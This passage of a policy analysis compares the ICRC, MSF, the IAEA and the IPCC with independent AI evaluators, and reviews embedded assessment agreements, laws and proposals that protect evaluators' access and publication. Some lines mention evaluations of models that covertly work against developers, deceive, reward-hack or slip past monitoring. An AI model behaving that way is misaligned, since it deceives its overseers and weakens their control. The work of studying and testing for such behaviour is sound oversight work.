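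Under its own conditions, the ICRC could arguably have condemned the abuse before the photographs appeared. The violations were serious and repeated, and its delegates had gathered the evidence themselves. It was harder to say whether private talks had failed, because the authorities kept assuring the ICRC that they took its findings seriously and would act. An AI developer could keep an evaluator quiet with similar assurances. If the evaluator set a deadline, it could treat any promise the developer hadn't kept by then as a failure of private talks.

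### Doctors who speak publicly

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), a medical charity, takes a different view of silence. Young French doctors who had worked in the Biafran war in Nigeria helped to found it, outraged that the Red Cross wouldn't say publicly what had happened there, according to MSF Australia's *Advocacy and témoignage*. MSF's original charter still prohibited public positions. But by 1997 MSF had adopted principles that treated bearing witness as an "integral complement" to medical work, according to Alternatives Humanitaires' *Communiquer, témoigner, résister*.

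MSF has lost access by speaking out. During the famine in Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, the government expelled MSF's French section after it publicly criticised the forced relocation of people. MSF's *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986* (2026) describes these events in detail, including the Belgian section's more cautious approach.

Even so, MSF doesn't always speak out. Laurence Binet, who writes its case studies, said in Faith & Leadership's *Laurence Binet* that its most important recurring dilemma was whether to speak or keep its operations running. MSF hasn't always made the same choice. In some countries it now has little choice. Weissman writes in *Silence Heals* that Ethiopia, Russia and a growing number of other states oblige MSF to keep strict confidentiality.

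The ICRC regards more public approaches as complementary to its own. In the same war, MSF can tell journalists about an attack on a hospital while the ICRC discusses it privately with the army responsible. AI evaluators could divide the work similarly, with some advising developers privately and others criticising them in public. But MSF can often learn about an attack from its own patients, while an outspoken evaluator would learn little about an unreleased model if developers gave access only to less outspoken ones.

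### How nuclear inspectors reach a verdict

The IAEA checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors report to the director general, currently Rafael Grossi, who reports to a 35-country board of governors. The board decides whether a country is in "non-compliance", meaning it has broken its obligations. The board can then report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

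This arrangement lets inspectors describe what they found without having to accuse a government of breaking the law. They can also report that they couldn't check something. The board can act if the agency can't verify that all the declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use, even without proof that the country is building a bomb.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. Inspectors had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran had failed to explain them. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The main events since then are as follows:

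| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declares a new enrichment site |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks, and the IAEA stops its inspections |
| 22 June 2025 | The United States attacks three nuclear sites |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA decides to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
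| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | Another war begins, in which attacks hit more nuclear facilities |
| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council |

Most of the dates for 2025 come from the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Reuters gives the same date for the original finding in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published in The Straits Times, and explains that reporting Iran to the Security Council required a separate resolution.

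### Did the finding cost the inspectors their access?

The attacks make it hard to establish whether Iran's suspension in July was punishment for the IAEA's critical finding in June. Iran declared its new enrichment site on the day of the finding, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The attacks prevented the visit. The finding could have affected access by itself only on the day it was made, and the visit was still scheduled then.

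Iran also gave different reasons for suspending cooperation, citing safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the board that nobody should attack nuclear facilities and that armed attacks on peaceful ones violated the UN Charter, but this evidently didn't satisfy Iran.

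Iran may have had other reasons too. Inspectors would find out how much of its enriched uranium had survived and where it was, and Iran may have wanted to keep that from its enemies. Israel can hardly have planned such a large operation in the single day after the vote, though the finding may have made the attacks easier to justify.

The end of the Cairo agreement is better evidence that criticism can lead a country to withdraw access, because Iran cancelled it on the same day that the board passed another resolution, with no new attack in between. Other causes are possible, though, since the old UN sanctions on Iran had returned that autumn and relations with Western governments were already very poor. The agreement also hadn't got inspectors into the bombed sites, so the IAEA lost a promise of access rather than access it was using.

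The attacks therefore explain the initial loss much better than the finding does. The later resolutions may have helped to prolong it, although Iran was already refusing access to the bombed sites before the board passed them. In June 2026 the board told Iran to declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors check it. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes this decision as a finding of non-compliance over the refusal of access itself.

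In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any sanctions there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran said it would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

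Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but had no access to the other facilities. They still couldn't account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA had estimated at 440.9 kg before the attacks of June 2025. That would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. In November, Grossi proposed that Iran let inspectors return gradually, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. His report repeated that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran hadn't diverted nuclear material, which means that evidence was missing, not that Iran has diverted any.

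Separating inspectors from judges did little to protect the IAEA from blame. Iran's diplomats accused it of "politically influenced reporting", although governments had cast the votes. One of those governments, the United States, backed the finding of 12 June and bombed Iran ten days later. If an AI evaluator handed its findings to a separate judge, the developer would need a reason to trust that judge, so a panel of rival companies would be a poor choice.

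### The climate panel's summaries

The IPCC, which two UN bodies set up in 1988, reviews published research on climate change. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In 2018, the panel reported that limiting global warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. It didn't tell governments to choose that limit or to tax petrol. The finding showed governments roughly what meeting the limit would take, and they could accept it even if they didn't want to pursue that limit.

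Scientists write the long chapters of an IPCC report and revise them after comments from other experts and governments. They also draft a much shorter summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary, going line by line at a meeting that can last for days. The scientists attend and can object to any change that conflicts with the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating each line.

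Delegates can change the meaning of a finding by changing a single word. At the climate panel's 1995 meeting in Madrid, the draft summary described human influence on the climate as "appreciable". After oil producers including Saudi Arabia objected, delegates settled on "discernible", according to a later account by John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting. That word was weaker but still scientifically defensible, and the sentence became one of the panel's most famous conclusions.

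The authors then revised one of the chapters, partly to make it consistent with the summary. The panel's rules allowed such revisions, but the American physicist Frederick Seitz accused them of corrupting the review process. Readers can become suspicious of even proper edits if they discover them afterwards.

Governments made much larger cuts in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the lead authors on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates had removed almost 75% of his part of the summary, including nearly all the examples and explanations. He thought many delegates had a conflict of interest, because they were also negotiating a climate agreement and didn't want to approve anything that could weaken their position.

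The longer chapters still contained what the summary had lost, but most politicians and journalists read only the summary. Because delegates could agree only on sentences that nobody objected to, the summary ended up more uninformative than false or biased towards one country.

Governments find it hard to dismiss a summary that their own delegates have approved line by line. A damaging statement about climate change is more useful in negotiations if Saudi Arabia has accepted it, even in a weaker form.

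An AI developer's approval could have similar value. OpenAI can't easily deny a fact it has checked and allowed METR to publish. But a developer reviewing an evaluator's draft usually argues only with the evaluator, while a government that wants to remove a sentence from an IPCC summary has to argue with other governments that want to keep it, in front of the scientists who wrote it.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

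The United Nations has adopted part of this model for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It asked the panel for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, in time for meetings of governments in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

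In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the panel didn't give governments the power they have in the IPCC to approve a summary line by line. Members can therefore write more frankly, but a government that dislikes a report can reject it more easily.

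The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, already worked much the same way. Thirty countries nominated experts to advise on it, but the scientists who wrote it had full discretion over the text. They described the risks of general-purpose AI and methods for reducing them, but did not recommend particular policies.

Both bodies review other people's research and don't test unreleased models for developers. If they decline to say whether a government should regulate AI, anyone can read the same studies and give an opinion, which isn't possible with an evaluator's confidential tests.

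### Rules that evaluators could copy

The three older organisations divide the work differently:

| Body | Who finds the facts | Who judges | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Its own delegates | The ICRC | The ICRC, in exceptional cases |
| IAEA | Its inspectors | A board of 35 countries | The IAEA, after reporting to governments |
| IPCC | Scientists reviewing published research | Each government, for its own policies | The IPCC, after governments approve the summary |

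METR does all three jobs itself when it reviews a developer's safety case. It could adopt several of the other bodies' rules without a treaty.

An evaluator that published its conditions for condemning a release could start from the ICRC's four conditions. It would need to make them more precise, because a developer could argue for weeks about whether a danger was "major".

To apply the ICRC's rule on selective quotation, an evaluator would need a clause in its contract with the developer. If the developer quoted a favourable sentence in a launch announcement, the evaluator could publish the rest of its report, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A developer could avoid this by not using the evaluator's name in its marketing.

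Like the IAEA, an evaluator could also report that it could not verify a claim. Apollo did something close to this when it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Such a statement reveals few secrets and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but it prevents the developer from presenting an unfinished test as a successful one.

The IPCC's conditional statements would suit evaluators that don't want to judge releases. For example, an evaluator could write that if a developer wants to stop novices from getting help with a pathogen, its present safeguards are not enough. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but the public would know what the decision involved.

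Other protections depend on law. The Third Geneva Convention entitles the ICRC to visit prisoners of war in conflicts between states, but in civil wars it has to ask for access. Iran has a treaty obligation to accept inspections, and Grossi insisted that it couldn't suspend this obligation by passing a domestic law. Iran kept the inspectors out anyway, but the IAEA could report the refusal as a breach. When Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test a model before release, it broke no comparable obligation.

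Several international courts also recognise the ICRC's right to withhold confidential information, a right the ICRC says no other organisation has. A government can therefore talk to ICRC delegates without expecting them to testify later. An AI evaluator can promise a developer confidentiality, but a court or legislature might still order it to hand over its records.

The ICRC also sets its own confidentiality policy, so it can decide when a government has forfeited that confidentiality. An AI evaluator must usually keep findings confidential under its contract with the developer. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would need OpenAI's written approval before using confidential findings to condemn an unreleased model.

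## Which rules would let an evaluator speak and keep its access?

Evaluators tried to get better terms in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised them freedom over what they published. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The agreements announced since then let some evaluators criticise a developer without its approval, but do much less to protect evaluators' access afterwards.

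### What the developers wanted to control

The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator watched by a company employee would struggle to question staff in confidence. The bar on working at two developers at once is easier to defend, but experienced evaluators are so scarce that it could leave some developers without any.

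Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved a right of approval only over reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it routinely redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Even if these replies are accurate, developers could still have a great deal of control over what evaluators publish. A company that can't change an evaluator's conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is confidential. One contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing any confidential information without the developer's consent.

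### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (basic technical design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the need is great enough.

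Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Suppose METR finds that Anthropic's monitoring missed a third of the attacks in a test. Anthropic might redact the description of the attacks because it could help someone repeat them. If Anthropic also redacted the failure rate, METR could tell readers that it considered this redaction unjustified, and they could ask Anthropic about it.

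Even narrow categories can contain the best evidence, though. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most convincing.

Newer evaluators start with less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish while the company checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. Limiting access during these checks makes sense, but requiring approval to publish is harder to justify. Evaluators with less access have less confidential information to leak, and Anthropic could protect its secrets with the same narrow redactions that it applies to METR. The approval rule also means that newer evaluators, which most need Anthropic's goodwill, must get its permission to publish criticism of it.

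METR has more freedom to speak, but its access still depends on Anthropic. The company chose METR, set up the arrangement voluntarily, and has no legal duty to keep METR's staff in its offices after an unwelcome report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gave its four embedded evaluators different tasks, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
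- METR is carrying out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

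The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. That disclosure should at least make readers suspicious.

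Apollo may not hear employees' accounts at all. If an employee who isn't on a list of pre-approved staff contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees may be particularly reluctant to contact Apollo after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had complained about their contact with outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

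OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. But evaluators can only ask to speak to people they know about, whereas an evaluator reading Slack might discover that a team she had never heard of was worried about a model.

OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted outside researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

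Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce published the announcement on 13 November, so the findings are unlikely to appear before the end of the year. Apollo's four months run into 2027.

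The closest thing to an early result is the exercise at OpenAI that METR published on 22 October, before these agreements. According to METR, it revealed several previously unknown weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI is evidently willing to let outsiders publish its mistakes. But a company can take credit for fixing its monitoring, and would find it much harder to welcome a report that it shouldn't have trained a model at all.

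### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had already set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard. Under its guidance, an evaluation often needs at least twenty business days, but SecureBio went ahead with four days for GPT-6 Astra, which shows how weak a voluntary standard can be. If five evaluators insist on twenty days and a sixth accepts four, the developer can hire the sixth.

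The open letter of September 2026 went further on embedded evaluation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October. Its conditions cover four subjects:

- On conflicts of interest, a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
- On access, evaluators should be able to see broadly across the developer.
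- On findings, evaluators should have independent control.
- On retaliation, evaluators should have protection.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the rules on conflicts of interest, access and findings, except for the excluded categories and the redactions. Accenture's work for Anthropic goes against the rule on other business. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall well short of the rule on access.

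Retaliation is the hardest of the four to prevent by contract. A developer that resents a report can let the agreement expire and say it wants different expertise next time. An evaluator could ask for a long agreement with a fixed number of assessments, which would protect it until the final one. Protecting it after that would require someone other than the developer to choose the next evaluator, or a law that makes developers accept evaluation whether or not they like the results.

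### What the law requires

The strongest American law on the subject is Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which became law in July 2026 and requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these as audits of catastrophic risk assessments. The law's wording, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. It requires a developer to "retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the relevant section of the law. That section also requires the developer to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it uses outside assessors.

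An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without saying whether the framework was good. If the company promises to test each model's knowledge of pathogens and does so, it may pass the audit even if the test is too easy. The law also lets the developer hire the auditor, but a developer that dismisses a critical auditor must find another, whereas at present it can go without one. The auditor can also point out that the law requires it to report bad findings, as a financial auditor can.

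California took the opposite approach. SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods, and need the designation by 2028. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These rules let the state keep unqualified evaluators from claiming the title, but SB 813 doesn't require any developer to use a designated organisation, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. A developer such as OpenAI can still refuse access to a qualified evaluator.

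Two other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut created a pilot programme in May 2026 with up to five verification organisations, and in April Virginia told a state commission to study whether the idea was feasible.

Europe's rules on outside evaluation are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

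Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, for instance if a developer has searched reasonably and found nobody suitable. It also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, a gap that Charnock and colleagues had criticised in their earlier paper on access to models. A developer could call five days with a chat window appropriate, and an evaluator would have no definition to cite in response.

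The White House Accord of September 2026 is a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't say how to carry it out, according to Reuters. It isn't a law, but it may have had some effect, because OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the Accord.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, would require organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess large frontier developers every six months. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to CAISI. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

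| Measure | Force | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | The developer, which also hires it | A yearly audit is compulsory | The developer's framework, including its use of outside assessors |
| California SB 813 | Law; designation by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | No duty to admit anyone | No evaluation is compulsory |
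| EU code of practice | Binding on signatories in practice | The developer | "Appropriate", undefined | Reports go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not specified | No right | Not specified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, not passed | Commerce would license the candidates | An assessment every six months | To verify that developers are reducing catastrophic risks |

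No measure in force gives a particular evaluator a right to return after it criticises a developer. Four designs, some already in use elsewhere, could address different parts of this problem.

### Assigning and paying evaluators through a pool

In a pool, developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body uses to hire and assign evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues argue for separating whoever pays from whoever evaluates, and Anthropic has said that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, because auditors there reported far more truthfully under a package of changes that included random assignment and central payment.

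A pool would remove most of an evaluator's risk of losing future work. Suppose six evaluators are qualified to assess a model and the fund picks one at random. An evaluator that condemned the developer's last model has a one-in-six chance of getting the next assignment, the same as one that praised it.

Developers would probably demand a right to reject some candidates, and a limited right may be tolerable. In the earlier example of ten honest evaluators, the average estimate of the risk fell from 5.5% to 2% when the developer picked the three with the lowest estimates. If it could only reject the two with the highest estimates, the average would be 4.5%. The fund could reduce the bias further by accepting only objections based on a stated conflict of interest.

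Assigning evaluators purely at random would also produce some mismatches, such as virologists checking a company's computer security. The fund would need to group evaluators by skill before drawing lots, and some specialities might have only one or two.

Whoever runs the fund becomes the new target for pressure. If developers sit on its board, they may favour gentle evaluators, and if politicians control it, they may favour domestic companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The nonprofit could remove an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and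 developers.

The paper has several authors from METR, Apollo and other evaluators, which would gain work if governments adopted its ideas. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but the developers who prefer the present system also benefit from it.

Choosing evaluators at random from a pool doesn't determine what they may see or say. If OpenAI had accepted a randomly chosen team for the Hugging Face investigation but kept the same dates, questions and power to redact, the public would have learned little more.

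### Publishing every result

A duty to publish would require an evaluator to state publicly, for each assessment, whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, doesn't support it, or isn't enough to tell. The duty is meant to stop developers from releasing only flattering reports and to let readers interpret an evaluator's silence.

The third result matters because evaluators often reach it. An evaluator that had four days and limited access would otherwise have to claim more than its evidence supports or publish nothing. Reporting this result lets it be accurate, in terms the developer will find hard to advertise.

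But an evaluator could also use "insufficient evidence" to avoid upsetting anyone. If it had found something alarming, it might choose that verdict in the hope of being invited to look further. The rules could discourage this by making the evaluator list what was missing, who had withheld it, and what it would have concluded from the evidence it did have. Charnock and colleagues suggest a related rule for access, under which a developer would have to provide any information an evaluator asked for or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

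They recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer hasn't yet followed. The developer would then publish a response and a plan. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or a similar body, and in the worst cases to the government. These steps give an evaluator options between raising a concern privately with its technical contact and condemning the company in public.

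Brundage and colleagues warn that published results can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They recommend that each report state the conditions under which it stops being valid. An approval of one version of a model could then expire automatically when the developer retrains that version.

If evaluation is optional, a duty to publish every result may lead developers to order fewer evaluations or ask only questions whose answers they already know. The duty therefore works best alongside a law like that of Illinois, which requires the audit. A public register that lists each assessment's questions before the work begins would also make it harder to drop an awkward question halfway through.

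### Announcing when a developer withdraws

The Frontier Risk Report let companies withdraw without disclosure, so the public couldn't learn whether any had. A notice rule would remove that option by requiring the evaluator and developer to announce the start of an assessment, or register it confidentially if the model was secret, and to say publicly if either side ended it early.

Publicly traded American companies already follow a rule of this kind. When a company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company normally has four business days to announce the change. It must say whether the two had disagreed about the accounts, and ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with that description. The company can still dismiss an auditor it dislikes, but investors quickly hear about it from both sides.

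An AI version could be just as short. The developer would state why it ended the arrangement, and the evaluator would say whether it agreed, without revealing any findings. If the developer said it had run out of staff to help and the evaluator declined to confirm this, a journalist would have reason to ask why the arrangement ended.

The embedded agreements of 2026 go partway towards this because the companies announced them. People would probably notice if six METR employees left Anthropic and no report appeared. It would be much harder to spot Anthropic removing one topic from the team's work, so the notice should also cover major changes of scope.

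Some developers would refuse to start an assessment that they couldn't leave quietly. This is a serious objection while participation is voluntary, and METR apparently accepted silent exits to get four competitors to take part. If participation became compulsory, the objection would largely disappear, because a developer could no longer avoid embarrassment by staying away.

### Investigators with legal powers

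The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run the main model, choose the dates or examine OpenAI's safeguards. A public body with legal powers wouldn't have needed OpenAI's agreement to do any of this.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval. It invites the manufacturer to contribute technical knowledge, since nobody else understands the aircraft as well, but it controls the investigation. The board can't punish anyone or order changes, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to dispute its reports.

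With similar powers, AI investigators could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the encrypted model and make it available for tests. They could also have asked directly about other incidents, which might have revealed the German wiki case sooner. An investigator could offend OpenAI without losing access, because the law would require it to return after the next serious incident.

Prosecutors can compel evidence too, but their job is to prove a case rather than explain what happened. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over records that no evaluator has seen, but OpenAI's lawyers will want employees to say as little as possible.

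The risk of lawsuits can also make voluntary evaluation less attractive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear an embedded evaluator will find wrongdoing that exposes them to legal action. A contract can set out what happens if a court demands the evaluator's notes, but it can't prevent the court from demanding them.

Accident investigators arrive too late to affect the release of a dangerous model. They would also need a clear definition of a serious incident, one that includes near misses, and a rule that companies must report every one. Otherwise the developer would decide when to call them in, as OpenAI did with METR. Since a government would appoint the investigators, they might go easy on companies it favoured. Fixed terms would offer some protection, as would a rule that they publish on their own authority.

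The designs complement one another:

| Design | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Developers choose and reward gentle evaluators | Access and publication terms |
| Duty to publish | Developers hide unfavourable results | Developers can commission less |
| Notice of withdrawal | Developers leave unnoticed | Fewer may join voluntarily |
| Legal investigators | Developers limit questions and evidence | They act only after an incident |

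### Trade secrets and security

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some things from evaluators. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop could be worth as much to a rival, and an evaluator who learned it might take it to her next job without meaning to.

Some technical methods reduce what evaluators and developers have to reveal to each other. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its prompts or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides approved the test code in advance, then the encrypted prompts and weights entered a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This prevented Google from training Gemini on the prompts and AVERI from leaking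 the weights.

This answers the objection for question-and-answer tests. It is less useful for checking whether a company ignored warnings from its staff, which requires reading documents and talking to people. AVERI also gave its results to Google confidentially and published no safety score, so although the test preserved secrecy, the public has not yet benefited from it.

For work inside a developer, Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, physical separation from unrelated projects, limits on what evaluators can take away, and waiting periods before they work for a competitor. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols for a secure on-site environment and for these waiting periods. Such precautions are preferable to a veto over reports because they restrict the information evaluators can take with them rather than what they can conclude.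 Supervision can also limit their conclusions, so it shouldn't extend to interviews.

Hackers can also target evaluators. METR keeps the code for each evaluation in a private copy that only the people working on it can open. Even so, it disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and someone had later systematically probed its public systems. METR believed neither incident had exposed sensitive information.

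These incidents support the developers' concern, but they are also a reason to embed evaluators. An evaluator who examines a model on the developer's own hardware doesn't need to copy it to a small nonprofit with fewer security staff. These developers already trust thousands of employees with such access, and any of them could leave for a rival.

### Cost and scarce expertise

Evaluation takes time from both the developer's staff and the evaluator, and may delay other work. Standard contracts would save some of that time because the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate redaction rules every time. A developer can also appoint one person to find records and arrange interviews, though that person shouldn't be able to decide whom the evaluator meets.

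Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies, since Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its work with Accenture. A small developer might find a yearly audit much harder to afford. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid this problem by covering only large frontier developers, and a pool could charge each company according to its size.

The shortage of people is more serious. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, and he thought METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produced.

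AI can help with the reading, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace human readers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said their AI agents often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

Some of the proposed rules would make the shortage worse. Suppose 60 people in the world can assess the alignment of a frontier model, and five developers each need a team of six throughout the year, or 30 people in total. If teams change every year and nobody may work for a second developer until a year after leaving the first, the other 30 are always waiting, and nobody is left to investigate an accident or check another team's work. A shorter waiting period, or one that applies only to people who saw the most sensitive secrets, would free some of those 30.

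Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia and subcontract work to specialists, so no organisation needs every skill. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve independent verification for uses where the possible harm is serious enough, and rely on a company's internal tests or existing sector rules elsewhere. Illinois doesn't require its first audits until 2028, which leaves time to train more people, but developers that offer higher salaries can hire them away once they are skilled.
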